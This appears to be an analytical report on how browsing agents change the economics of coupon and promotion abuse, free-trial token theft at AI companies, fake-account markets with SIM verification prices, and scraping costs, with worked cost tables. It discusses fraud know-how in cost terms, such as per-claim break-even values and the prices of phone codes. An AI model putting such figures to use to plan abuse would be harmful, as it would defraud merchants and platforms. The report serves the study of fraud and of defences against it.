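Economists mainly explain coupons as a way to charge customers different prices. In *A Price Discrimination Theory of Coupons*, Narasimhan (1984) treats shoppers as weighing the money a coupon saves against the effort of using it. Busy people decide the saving isn't worth the effort and pay full price. Coupon users care more about price, so the shop gains sales it would otherwise lose and doesn't have to cut the price for everybody. Narasimhan tested this against household purchase diaries. Reimers and Xie later tested the theory in *Do Coupons Expand or Cannibalize Revenue?*, which followed alcohol sales at restaurants that offered online coupons. The coupons raised demand while they ran and raised profits on average, as the theory predicts.

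If a coupon takes no effort to use, it is simply a price cut for everyone.

### When the effort disappears

A hypothetical shop has six customers. Five busy buyers value a product at $10, and one patient buyer values it at $8. The shop charges $10 and offers a $2 coupon. Using the coupon would take a busy buyer $3 worth of effort, but it takes the patient buyer none.

| Situation | Busy buyers pay | Patient buyer pays | Shop's income |
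|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon takes effort | $10 each | $8 | $58 |
| Agents make the coupon effortless | $8 each | $8 | $48 |
| Shop withdraws the coupon | $10 each | Doesn't buy | $50 |

Each buyer uses the coupon once, as its terms allow, so none of them commits fraud. The agent's user pays only a few cents for a short browser task.

Each busy buyer who starts using an agent costs the shop $2. When four of the five do, the shop takes in $50, the same as it would without the coupon. If the fifth does too, the shop is better off withdrawing the coupon. The busy buyers then pay $10 again, the patient buyer goes without the product, and the shop earns $8 less than it did at the start.

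The result depends on the mix of customers. With three busy buyers and one patient one, the shop takes in $32 if everybody uses the coupon and $30 if it withdraws the coupon. So the shop would keep the low price, and the busy buyers would keep their savings.

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a similar change in a car-rental market. The sellers charged fees that attentive renters could avoid, so, as with coupons, people who took no trouble paid more. Language models played the renters, the sellers and the assistants that half the renters received. When sellers could not change their terms, an assistant saved its user $13.70 per day. When sellers could respond, they raised the daily rate and cut the fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. Of that, $3.70 came from assistants making sure that a renter got a car at all, so only about $5 resembles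 a coupon saving.

Renters without an assistant paid about 40 cents a day more, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. They fared better than the patient buyer because sellers dropped many of the fees for everybody. But the simulated renters read the small print on 82.5% of days, while studies find that only 0.1% to 1% of real shoppers open it. Real sellers may also respond in other ways. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make searching easier but also to lead to more obscure pricing.

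### One person, many claims

Promotion abuse in the strict sense involves repeated claims by one person. Merchants limit it by tying each claim to an identity, such as a phone number, payment card or delivery address. This raises k, the cost of other inputs, which may then include the price of a verified account. Merchants also cap the value of each claim, which lowers the cash-out value, v. Some make customers wait before using a reward, which ties up the abuser's money and lowers the success rate, p, by giving the merchant time to check the claim. These limits all make the offer less attractive to honest customers too.

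For many offers, a person has had to make each claim allowed within the limits, partly because promotions don't last long. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied Meituan, a Chinese shopping platform with more than 470 million users. Meituan ran over 300 promotions in six months, and 52% of them lasted less than three days. A script written for one of those short promotions would have had only that long to earn back its cost.

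Meituan's user-service team reported 315 cases of promotion abuse in the second half of 2024, involving 5,373 people, or about 17 per case. In one common form, organisers paid ordinary shoppers in cash or gifts to buy subsidised oil, milk or beer up to the per-account limit, then resold the goods at a higher price. In another, local dealers who earned cashback on sales got friends, relatives and strangers to place orders. Many participants also shopped normally on the platform, and some did not know they were breaking its rules.

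An invented example shows how much labour can matter. Suppose a claim takes a person four minutes, other inputs cost 30 cents, and half of all claims succeed. A browsing agent costs 11 cents per claim, about the price of a long task on the cheaper capable agents in October 2026.

| Who makes the claim | Automation cost (c) | Total cost | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person paid $15 an hour | $1.00 | $1.30 | $2.60 |
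| A person paid $3 an hour | 20 cents | 50 cents | $1.00 |
| A browsing agent | 11 cents | 41 cents | 82 cents |

In the card-testing example, free automation added one cent to a profit of $1.34. Agents make more difference here for someone whose time is worth $15 an hour, because they cut the break-even value by more than two thirds. For an organiser who already pays $3 an hour, it falls by only 18%. Agents should therefore do more to draw in people who never thought a second $5 discount worth the trouble than to raise the profits of groups that already hire cheap labour.

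The payments at Meituan probably overstate labour's share of the cost, because the recruited shoppers supplied real accounts with a history of normal purchases as well as their time. An agent replaces only the time. The 315 cases also overrepresent groups that moved physical goods, because most reports came from drivers and dealers who noticed oddities such as repeated deliveries of one product to the same place. A driver would rarely notice a person at home who claims the same discount five times.

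### Which costs fall with scale

In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), He Meng and Jia Long Loh, who work on fraud at the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company Grab, sort an organised abuser's costs by how they grow. Set-up costs, such as software and equipment, shrink per claim as the operation expands. Each account adds a further cost. The abuser also needs cash-out points, which are the merchant accounts, bank cards or accomplices used to collect the money. Each of these needs its own identity check or recruit, so the hundredth costs at least as much as the first.

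If a cash-out point costs b and can handle R claims, the campaign formula gives

Cost per claim = F / N + c + k + b / R

In an invented example, the alternative to the earlier $600 script is an agent that costs 11 cents per claim. Other inputs again cost 30 cents. A cash-out point costs $50 and handles 100 claims, which adds 50 cents to each.

| Claims | Cost per claim, script | Cost per claim, agent |
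|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.40 | 91 cents |
| 100,000 | 81 cents | 91 cents |

As before, the agent is cheaper only for the small operation. Neither kind of software reduces the 50 cents, which is more than half the cost at 100,000 claims.

He and Loh conclude that an organised group cannot be large, cheap to run and spread across many cash-out points at once. In the second half of 2025, abusers in one Southeast Asian market opened thousands of fake accounts and used coupons that covered most or all of a fare. They collected the money through only a few hundred cooperating drivers. The abuse lasted for months and fell in late November, when the company paused some promotions. The pause cut the abusers' v to zero, but honest passengers lost the offers too. The case fits the argument, but a group that spread its cash-out more widely might have escaped the company's notice and so be missing from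 the evidence.

The model works best where a bank or platform checks who receives the money. He and Loh say it weakens when abusers can resell digital goods automatically.

### Why computing power is worth stealing

Free trials of AI products fall into the exception for digital goods. In Every's *‘AI & I’ with Emily Glassberg Sands*, Sands, the head of data and AI at the payment company Stripe, explains that a free account for ordinary software cost its maker little and was worth little to a thief. An AI company, however, pays for computing each time it answers a user. Singh (2026), another Stripe executive, makes the same point in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*.

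Computing power also has many uses. Few people want a stolen seat in a sales database, but many specialised AI products run on a general language model, which an abuser may be able to use for something else. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder* (Vo, 2026), Claire Vo, who runs an AI tool for product managers on her own, says she "accidentally funded" maps for the video games Roblox and Fortnite.

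Stripe's figures give a rough idea of what one trial is worth. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, report that Stripe's fraud tool, Radar, blocked 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies and saved them an estimated $4.4 million, or $8 per trial. A large AI company that Sands describes spent $25 on language models for each trial. Fraudsters who resell access to leading models charge about a tenth of the official price, according to Papp (2026) in *Cheap AI Token Resellers*. At that discount, the $8 trial would sell for 80 cents and the $25 trial for $2.50. Under the invented costs above, the agent breaks even at 82 cents per trial, so it would lose slightly on the $8 trial and profit on the $25 one. Abusers who would otherwise have bought the computing power gain more, up to the full $8 or $25.

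A shop can hold back a sign-up bonus for two weeks, but a free trial is meant to let someone use the product now. In Roberts (2026), *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking...*, Sands says that abusers use agents to use up a trial's tokens in minutes, before any employee could investigate. The company can still ask for stronger proof of identity or give away less.

### What Stripe counted in 2026

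Stripe (2026) announced at its annual conference in April that one in six attempted sign-ups at the AI services that use it came from a bad actor, and that free-trial abuse had more than doubled in six months. Its fraud-prevention tool, Radar, had blocked more than 3.3 million risky sign-ups in a month at eight fast-growing AI companies, an average of nearly 14,000 a day at each.

Stripe's staff have given several versions of the first figure:

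| Source | Share | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe's April announcement | One in six | Attempted sign-ups made by a bad actor |
| Bakouch, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* | More than one in six | Sign-ups linked to multi-account abuse |
| Stripe's *How AI changes the fight against fraud* | 14% | New accounts suspected of multi-account abuse |
| Every's interview with Sands | About 7% | Sign-ups by multi-account abusers |

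Attempted sign-ups include those that a company rejects, which may explain part of the gap. The definitions also differ. Bakouch, a Stripe product manager, counts both coupon reuse and the spreading of stolen cards across several accounts as multi-account abuse. These figures don't support an estimate more precise than 7% to 17%, and they cover only companies that use Stripe.

Estimates of growth vary even more. Lin and Wang found 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025, Sands described a fourfold rise in six months, and abuse had "more than doubled" according to the April announcement. All three estimates depend on what Stripe's models detect, and Stripe was improving those models over the same period, so some of the increase may be abuse that previously went undetected. An increase is easier to believe than any particular rate, because AI companies describe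 the same problem from their own bills.

Stripe doesn't say how many of the sign-ups came from browsing agents. Sands attributes the rise to fraudsters' use of AI and to the higher value of what they can take, and the second cause probably matters more at the largest companies. According to the conference talk, one user opened more than 86,000 accounts at a single AI company and never made a legitimate payment. At 11 cents per account, using an agent would have cost about $9,500, compared with the $600 assumed above for a script. Agents are more likely to be the cheaper tool at companies as small as Vo's, which has lost tens of thousands of dollars to abuse over the past year.

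### How companies changed their trials

The expense of a trial to an AI company depends on how many of its users are abusers. If a trial costs g, a share x of trials go to abusers, and a share s of the honest users go on to pay, then

Cost per paying customer = g / ((1 − x) × s)

Sands's example company spent $25 per trial and converted 4% of trials into paid accounts, so each paying customer cost it $625. Roberts reports that another Stripe client, or perhaps the same one, raised its conversion rate from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3 by blocking fraudulent accounts. If the number of paying customers did not change, 88% of the earlier trials must have gone to accounts it later blocked. At $25 per trial, the cost per paying customer would fall from $625 to $75.

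With abuse at one in six, that $75 would rise only to $90. Most companies could absorb that increase, but one where x reaches 88% could not keep its trial going for long. The average does not show how unevenly abuse is spread. Lin and Wang found that AI start-ups with open sign-up and direct access for other software faced ten times as many attempts as AI companies that sell to large businesses.

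Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, tried several of the possible responses in turn. Jacob Witt, a product manager there, told Stripe's conference that the company at first offered generous trials without asking for a card, because in 2023 many people still doubted that AI was useful. The computing cost of trials eventually approached, and may have exceeded, that of some groups of paying customers. Cursor began requiring a card before the trial and lost few conversions. Later it ended trials altogether and kept a free plan that allows a few minutes of use. Witt says every promotion now has to be sized with fraud in mind.

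Stripe, which sells a tool for screening free trials, advises companies to keep them. But Witt found that at Cursor, even among trusted users, a trial made little difference to how many went on to pay. Cursor was well known by then, though, and a little-known start-up may need a trial to show what its product does. Vo, who also ended her company's free trial, had spent nearly all her engineering effort on trial abuse.

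Asking for a card earlier has drawbacks too. According to Sands, some companies responded to abuse by refusing virtual cards, which are card numbers that banks and payment apps issue for a single purchase or a short time. About 15% of legitimate card transactions at AI companies use them. Stripe says its screening models flag 155,000 trials a day as fraudulent with 95% precision, which implies that nearly 8,000 of those trials are genuine.

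### What promotion abuse costs merchants

No independent body publishes regular figures on losses to promotion abuse. Card fraud shows up in chargebacks, but a successful coupon abuser looks like a new customer, and nobody files a dispute.

Most published loss totals come from companies that sell protection against abuse. Stripe's *Defend against customer abuse, from sign-up to usage* puts last year's global losses at $200 billion, but that sum combines refund abuse, free-trial abuse and unpaid bills, and the page credits it only to "Stripe data". It also cites a survey by the Merchant Risk Council, an industry group, in which 64% of merchants reported more abuse by their own customers, but that figure doesn't show how much abuse increased.

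Li and colleagues describe their work as the first study of promotion abuse, and some of the team work for Meituan. They estimate losses of $10 million a year, which is about 2 cents per user. A platform in another country, with different offers and checks, could lose far more or far less.

Even a careful count of abusive claims would not measure the shop's loss. Someone who takes a $10 discount twice but would otherwise have paid full price the second time costs the shop $10. If that person would never have bought again at full price, and the discounted price still covers the cost of the goods, the shop loses nothing. The face value of abused coupons therefore overstates what shops lose on them. There is less room for this error when an AI company gives away computing power, because it pays for every answer whether or not the user would ever have become a customer.

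## Fake accounts

Someone who wants to claim a free trial fifty times needs fifty accounts, and can either open them or buy them. Spammers, scammers and sellers of fake followers have the same choice, and many of them buy. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023), criminals need a large supply because companies close fraudulent accounts quickly, and would rather spend their time on the fraud itself than on opening accounts. An account is one of the buyer's other inputs, k, and its price is the seller's cash-out value, v.

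Motoyama (2011), in *Understanding the Role of Outsourced Labor in Web Service Abuse*, reasons that an account's price mostly reflects how hard it is to get past the site's checks, since nobody has to manufacture the account. At the time, an account at one webmail provider that required only a CAPTCHA cost as little as half a cent. A phone-verified account at Craigslist, a classified advertising site, cost about $4.50, or 900 times as much. A rush of buyers can also raise the price for a while, even if the site's checks stay the same.

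### What a phone code costs

Most large platforms require new users to enter a code sent by SMS, and sellers rent out phone numbers that can receive one such code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of one verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

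According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 sellers and ranked them by web traffic. From the top ten, they chose mainly those that published both prices and stock. A program collects the price and the number of verifications on offer for each combination of country and platform. Offers with more stock count more in the averages.

University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* lists average prices for the year to July 2025:

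| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | 26 cents |
| United Kingdom | 10 cents |
| Russia | 8 cents |

The university attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification to buy them. It does not say how much each contributes.

These are asking prices, and a cheap verification may not work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and over 90% with another. If a buyer paid the American average of 26 cents for every try, a success would cost $1.24 from the first seller and less than 29 cents from the second. Weighting by stock can also lower the average, because a large stock of unwanted cheap numbers counts for more than a few good ones that sell out.

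The price of a verification code for a minor site is weak evidence of how strict that site's own checks are. Dek says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, and that sellers recover its cost from the most popular apps and then profit from the rest. Other customers may therefore have paid for the card by the time someone buys a code for an obscure shop.

### Messaging apps and elections

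Verifications for several large social networks and shopping sites averaged 8 to 12 cents worldwide, while WhatsApp averaged $1.02 and Telegram 89 cents. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the study, told The Jerusalem Post that messaging apps might cost more because they vet new accounts more strictly. According to the university's announcement, messaging apps also show a user's phone number, which reveals its country, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. On a social network, other users usually can't see the number's country, so a number from the cheapest country is enough.

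The researchers used this difference to look for political campaigns. They followed prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on social networks such as Facebook and Instagram. They think influence campaigns were probably buying local phone numbers.

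That explanation fits the pattern, but an app that tightened its checks before a vote would produce the same rise. The index records prices and stock rather than sales, so it is hard to use it to determine whether prices rose because more people were buying or because accounts became harder to verify. The rise is also too small to deter anyone. At the worldwide average, 500 WhatsApp verifications would cost about $590 instead of $510.

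### What a mass suspension did to prices

The best evidence on how this market reacts to a platform's defences is more than ten years old. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents. Sellers rarely raised their prices, and never by more than 3 cents. They delivered 70% of orders within a day. Much of the stock was ready in advance. The accounts had a median age of 31 days when sold, and one seller's were nearly a year old.

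Extra checks raised prices. Accounts cost $47 per thousand with a confirmed email address and $30 without one. On Facebook, sellers advertised phone-verified accounts at 45 cents to $1.50 and others at 10 cents, though the researchers didn't have permission to buy these accounts and check that they were genuine. Sellers advertised phone verification alone at 10 to 15 cents in very large orders and 25 cents in smaller ones. The American average was 26 cents in 2024–25, so the price of getting past a phone check seems to have hardly changed in twelve years.

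The researchers then used patterns in the accounts they had bought to find several million others from the same sellers, and Twitter disabled 95% of them. Immediately afterwards, the researchers ordered 14,067 more accounts from ten sellers. Prices barely changed and deliveries were on time, but Twitter had already suspended 90% of the accounts when they arrived. Among accounts bought two weeks later, the share was 54%.

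The asking price therefore hid most of the effect. Dividing the price by the share of accounts that worked gives the real price of a working one:

| | Asking price | Share that work | Price per working account |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all accounts work | 4 cents | 100% | 4 cents |
| Just after the suspension | 4 cents | 10% | 40 cents |
| Two weeks later | 4 cents | 46% | 8.7 cents |

The table uses the median price and assumes no refunds or replacements. Some sellers normally replaced dead accounts, but one replied that all its stock was gone and that other sellers had the same problem. The suspension briefly raised the real price about tenfold, and after two weeks buyers were still paying about twice as much as before.

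Twitter's action affected few honest users. Thomas and colleagues estimated that 99.9942% of the suspended accounts were fraudulent, which leaves about 58 genuine users per million suspensions.

Thomas and colleagues estimated that the 27 sellers together earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in a year from Twitter accounts, an average of about $4,700 to $17,000 each, although many also sold accounts for other sites. Spam businesses that used such accounts earned tens of millions of dollars. Buyers earning that much can afford a large rise in the price of accounts, so higher prices mainly stop the least profitable uses.

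### Phone checks and hired labour

An earlier way of getting accounts was to hire people to make them. Motoyama and his colleagues studied this using 842,199 jobs posted on a large freelance-work website between 2004 and 2011. They read a random sample of 2,000 and judged about 30% to be for abuse, most often writing articles and planting links to raise a site's search ranking. Using a classifier, they then found about 9,400 jobs in the full set that asked for accounts.

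Craigslist began requiring phone verification in some sections in March 2008 and extended it in May. Demand for verified accounts jumped. The price employers offered reached $4 by the end of the year, then fell to about $2. It briefly passed $5 in October 2009 and then stayed between $2 and $3 through 2010.

The phone check made accounts expensive but didn't end the spam. Employers posted more and more jobs placing advertisements on Craigslist, and the price they offered per advertisement almost quadrupled within a year. When the researchers posted test jobs, workers asked for $3 to $6 per verified account and 40 to 65 cents per advertisement. At those prices, a $4 account pays for itself after seven to ten advertisements, so the check works best when the site can also close the account before the tenth.

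Buyers also had to allow for faulty or duplicate accounts. When the researchers ordered webmail accounts from several workers, the share that worked ranged from 16% to 100%. One worker, whose customer rating was 9.6 out of 10, filled an order for 5,000 accounts by pasting the same 508 repeatedly, and only about 80 of those worked.

### Enforcement since 2023

In December 2023 Microsoft obtained a New York court order and took down the websites of a Vietnam-based group it calls Storm-1152. Microsoft says the group had created about 750 million Microsoft accounts for sale and earned "millions of dollars". Even if it earned $9 million, that would be 1.2 cents per account. Its customers included ransomware gangs, for whom a price of a cent or two per account is negligible.

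Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* reports that sign-up traffic fell by about 60% straight after the action, roughly the share of sign-ups that the company and its partners later found to be abusive. The group came back with a new site, and Microsoft filed a second suit the following July. The traffic figures come from Microsoft and Arkose Labs, which sells protection for sign-up pages and worked on the case. They cover sign-up attempts but not prices. Sellers may also have had accounts in stock that they could keep selling, as sellers of Twitter accounts did in 2012.

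Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) describes a European police operation against a service that supplied phone numbers from over 80 countries. Its customers used the numbers to set up close to 50 million fake accounts. Authorities arrested seven people and seized 40,000 SIM cards and 1,200 SIM boxes, which are devices that hold many cards. The fake accounts come to about 1,250 per seized card, so customers must have used each number on many sites or the operators must have kept replacing cards.

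The Latvian State Police's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās* puts the losses of at least 3,200 known victims at nearly €5 million, or about 10 cents per account. Many victims never report a fraud, so the true figure is higher, but most of the accounts were probably used in ways that took no money directly from anyone.

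Britain chose to ban this equipment, which the government calls SIM farms. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and the government had said the ban would start six months later. (The Cambridge announcement wrongly dates the law to April 2025.) The Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business* describes new offences of supplying and possessing a SIM farm, with exceptions for people who have a good reason or made proper checks. Some businesses use such devices legitimately, and the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives police and the public guidance on telling legitimate devices from illegal ones. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reports that by early November, a trial in which a mobile operator shared intelligence with the National Crime Agency had helped to locate and disrupt criminal farms.

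It is still unclear whether any of this changed prices. The Cambridge team's published analysis ends in July 2025, before the European raid and the British law. The index still collects prices, so the newer data could be checked. The Twitter case suggests also looking at how many verifications work.

The clearest market response so far came after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others. As of September 2025, the sellers in the index had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, though those based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

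### Creation, verification and upkeep

An account has up to three costs. Someone has to fill in the sign-up form, obtain a phone code, and, for some uses, keep the account looking active until it is needed. If q is the share of accounts that survive until then,

Cost per usable account = (creation + verification + upkeep) / q

Browsing agents don't make fake accounts much cheaper to create. On large sites, scripts still cost less than agents, and where a person used to fill in the form, an agent saves only a few cents per account.

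Maintaining a fake account used to need people, because posting sensibly, replying to others and keeping friends took somebody's attention every week. In Motoyama's test jobs, workers asked a median of about 7 cents for a Facebook account and 2.6 cents for each friend. Giving the account 50 friends would have cost $1.30, nearly 19 times the price of the account. Those friends were often fake as well. When the researchers ordered a thousand followers each for a set of test pages, only one of the ten workers seemed to have used real people.

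In a hypothetical example, a person paid $3 an hour takes a minute to open an account and then makes ten two-minute visits a month for three months. An agent doing the same work costs 2 cents for the sign-up and 2 cents per visit. If no accounts are lost, each account costs $3.05 with the person and 62 cents with the agent.

| Price of the phone code | Upkeep | Cost by hand | Cost with an agent | Fall |
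|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | None | 30 cents | 27 cents | 10% |
| 25 cents | Three months | $3.30 | 87 cents | 74% |
| $5 | None | $5.05 | $5.02 | 0.6% |
| $5 | Three months | $8.05 | $5.62 | 30% |

In the second row the agent saves $2.43, of which $2.40 is upkeep. Agents therefore save little for someone who uses an account once and abandons it. They help most with accounts that must look regularly used, such as those for long-running scams or political campaigns.

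Browsing agents also weaken a platform's main sanction, closing accounts. Closing a three-month-old account used to destroy $3.30 of the abuser's work, and in this example it now destroys 87 cents. But every visit gives the platform more behaviour to judge, so a clumsy agent may lower q enough to outweigh the savings in wages.

Part of this saving probably predates browsing agents. The Cambridge announcement mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations, and a program can write posts without operating a browser. No public index tracks the price of upkeep, so it is hard to say how far that price has already fallen.

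### When phone and identity rules set the price

When a platform requires a phone number that costs more than creating and maintaining the account combined, the number is the account's main cost. In the example's $5 rows, the abuser would still pay $5 even if the agent were free. Min's *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* reports that the researchers behind the index believe regulating SIM cards and enforcing identity checks would raise the cost of fake accounts.

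The effect of a national rule depends on whether the platform requires a phone number from that country. If it accepts numbers from anywhere, the abuser pays the lowest price in the world, and Japan's rules protect Japanese users only from accounts that have to look Japanese. The 25-cent rows apply to such a platform, and the fall in upkeep costs matters a great deal there.

Sharing SIM cards between platforms also weakens limits on how many cards a person can hold. Rohan Kapoor (2026) reports in *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections* that India now limits each person to nine mobile connections, or six in some regions, and that operators had until 30 November 2026 to move to real-time checks. Under a limit of nine, a farm with 40,000 cards would need about 4,450 people to register them. If each person charged $20, the cost of a card would rise by $2.22, but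 the cost of an account would rise by only 11 cents if each card served 20 platforms. Recruiting that many people may be a bigger obstacle than paying them, since any of them could talk to the police.

SIM registration rules also apply to everyone who owns a phone. If 50 million people must register their SIM cards so that a farm cannot easily recruit 5,000 of them, the register holds the details of 10,000 honest people for each recruit the farm would need. Anyone who can see both the platform's records and the phone operator's can then link a pseudonymous account to a legal name. People without accepted identity documents may be unable to get a phone number.

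In Russia, operators must record the identifier of the device in which a foreigner will use a SIM card, as well as the customer's name. Агентство «Москва»'s *Закон об уголовной ответственности за нарушения при оформлении SIM-карт иностранцам* (2026) reports that since 6 August 2026, anyone who repeatedly breaks this rule can face criminal penalties, including prison.

Some buyers of throwaway numbers want only to keep their own number private. One seller told The Jerusalem Post that its customers included "ordinary individuals concerned about protecting their personal data." The seller has an obvious reason to say so, but some customers probably do fit that description, and an identity rule takes the option away from them along with the fraudsters. Anybody can look up what a SIM rule does to the price of a fake account, but there is no such figure for the loss of privacy, which makes it easy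 to leave out of the decision. (Proof of personhood, which aims to show that a user is a distinct person without revealing who, is an attempt to avoid this trade-off.)

A platform may be able to raise the price without a national register. When the index launched, an American number for WhatsApp cost about $3, nearly as much as the average Australian verification, although the United States has looser rules on buying SIM cards. Part of that price may reflect demand, but WhatsApp says it also screens users with "technical and behavioral signals", which could make many cheap numbers useless to a buyer.

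## Scraping

A scraper profits only from the data it collects, which is often worth a small fraction of a cent per page, and it usually needs no card, coupon or account. A few extra cents per attempt hardly matter in card testing, but they determine whether scraping is worth doing at all. Suppose the data on a million pages is worth $500. Scraping it makes a $400 profit at a hundredth of a cent per page and loses $500 at a tenth of a cent.

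### What a thousand pages cost

The cheapest method is a script that downloads pages without displaying them. *Crawling a billion web pages in just over 24 hours, in 2025* (Chan, 2025) describes copying 1.005 billion pages in 25.5 hours on 12 rented machines for $462, or 46 cents per million pages. That figure excludes test runs and Chan's time. In 2012, Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, paid a little under $580 to copy a quarter of a billion pages, so the cost per page fell by about 80% in 13 years without the use of browsing agents.

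Chan's crawler collected only each page's HTML, the code that holds its text and links. Many sites load their content with small programs that run in the visitor's browser, and copying those pages requires a real browser controlled by a script. Cloudflare's *Pricing* lists such browsers at 9 cents an hour. Assuming each page takes five seconds, one browser can copy 720 pages an hour.

For a browsing agent, the table uses Browser Use's figures of 1.9 cents for a simple task and 11 cents for a long one, and assumes each task covers one page.

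| Method | Cost per 1,000 pages | Cost per billion pages |
|---|---|---|
| Script, HTML only | 0.05 cents | $460 |
| Browser run by a script | 12.5 cents | $125,000 |
| Browsing agent, simple task | $19 | $19 million |
| Browsing agent, long task | $110 | $110 million |

The cheaper agent costs about 150 times as much as the browser and 41,000 times as much as the script. An agent may collect several pages in one task, but even at 20 pages per long task it would cost $5.50 per thousand pages.

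A collector who needs a model's judgement can also use the model much less. *Making Failure Safe* (2026) reports a test of 80 collection tasks. One method, in which a language model extracted the data during each run, used about 3,400 tokens per task and passed 81% of the tasks. At 10 cents per million tokens, the price of a cheap model, that is about 34 cents per thousand tasks. Fixed instructions prepared in advance used no tokens during the run and took about a third of the time, but passed only half the tasks.

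As with Browser Use's saved steps, a model can write the instructions once. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) estimates that collecting five facts from each of 500 profiles costs $150 with an agent that consults the model at every step, $15 if the agent reuses most of what it has read, and under 10 cents with the instructions written once. Chundru works for a company in this business, and the $150 depends on an expensive model. At the cheap model's price, the job's 50 million tokens would cost $5, which is still at least 50 times the cost of writing the instructions once.

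### Small collections

Bulk collectors are trying to fetch fewer pages, so expensive fetching methods have little appeal. Marco Altran, an engineer at the search engine Kagi, describes a system that indexes more than 100 million pages a month. It gets some of these pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, because reading a page there is "orders of magnitude cheaper" than visiting the site.

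Agents again have an advantage over scripts on jobs that involve a little work on each of many sites. Suppose a tenants' group wants the fees of 300 letting agencies, each with its own website and a price list in a different, hard-to-find place. A person who takes three minutes per site and earns $15 an hour would cost $225. A browsing agent at 11 cents per site would cost $33, plus some checking.

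Someone who wants to copy the listings of 300 small competitors would pay the same prices, but jobs of this size add little traffic. A thousand of them would total 300,000 pages, as many as Chan's crawler collected in about 27 seconds, so most scraping traffic will still come from scripts.

### Training crawlers and pages fetched on request

An AI company can train a model for millions of users on one copy of a page, but its assistants may fetch that page again for every question, so these fetches increase as people use assistants more.

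Cloudflare publishes the largest counts because its network carries traffic for more than 20% of the web. According to Cloudflare (2025), AI bots made 4.2% of requests for HTML pages that year, and Google's main crawler, which serves both search and AI, made another 4.5%. Fetches made at a user's request grew more than 15-fold. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that training accounted for 52% of requests from crawlers with a known purpose in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses Cloudflare's data for July to September and puts training at 47% of AI crawler requests, and search and user fetches together at 12%, up from 3% a year earlier.

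TollBit, which sells publishers a paywall for bots, counts visits to its customers' sites. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that AI accounted for one in 200 visitors at the start of 2025 and one in 50 by the second quarter. By the end of the year there was one AI visit for every 31 human visits, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. TollBit also found that training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters, while fetches to answer users' questions rose by about 33%.

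The fall in training crawls that TollBit reports does not necessarily contradict Cloudflare's figures. The two cover different periods, and Cloudflare reports a share of crawler requests while TollBit reports a change in volume. Publishers who install a bot paywall may also turn away more training crawlers than most sites do.

Other counts differ even more. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) takes its figure from the data company 51Degrees, which also found that visits from AI bots had risen by more than 60% in a year. A rise of that size from TollBit's one in 31 would give only about 5%. Like Thales and HUMAN, Cloudflare and TollBit profit when site owners worry about bots. The evidence that AI bot traffic is rising is much stronger than the evidence for how much it is rising.

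### What a crawler costs its host

The best evidence on hosting costs comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, which measures traffic on its own servers. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports that bandwidth for downloading images and video grew by 50% between January 2024 and spring 2025, which the foundation attributes mainly to scrapers feeding AI models. Bots account for 65% of the foundation's most expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views, according to its statement, reprinted in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors. The foundation also sells bulk access to its data, so it gains if heavy users move there, but it gives most of its content away and has less reason than a security company to exaggerate.

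Bots cost websites more per page than human readers do because they more often request pages that aren't cached. Wikimedia keeps popular pages in five caching centres, which handle most readers' requests. Wikimedia engineers explain in a slide presentation that crawlers also visit pages hardly anyone reads, so more of their requests go on to the main data centres.

Suppose a site spends one unit to send a stored copy of a page and 20 units to send a page from its main servers. People make a million requests, and stored copies serve 95% of them. Bots make 200,000 requests, and stored copies serve 10% of them. Bots then make a sixth of the requests but account for about 65% of the cost.

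| Visitors | Requests | Units of cost | Share of requests | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 1.95 million | 83% | 35% |
| Bots | 200,000 | 3.62 million | 17% | 65% |

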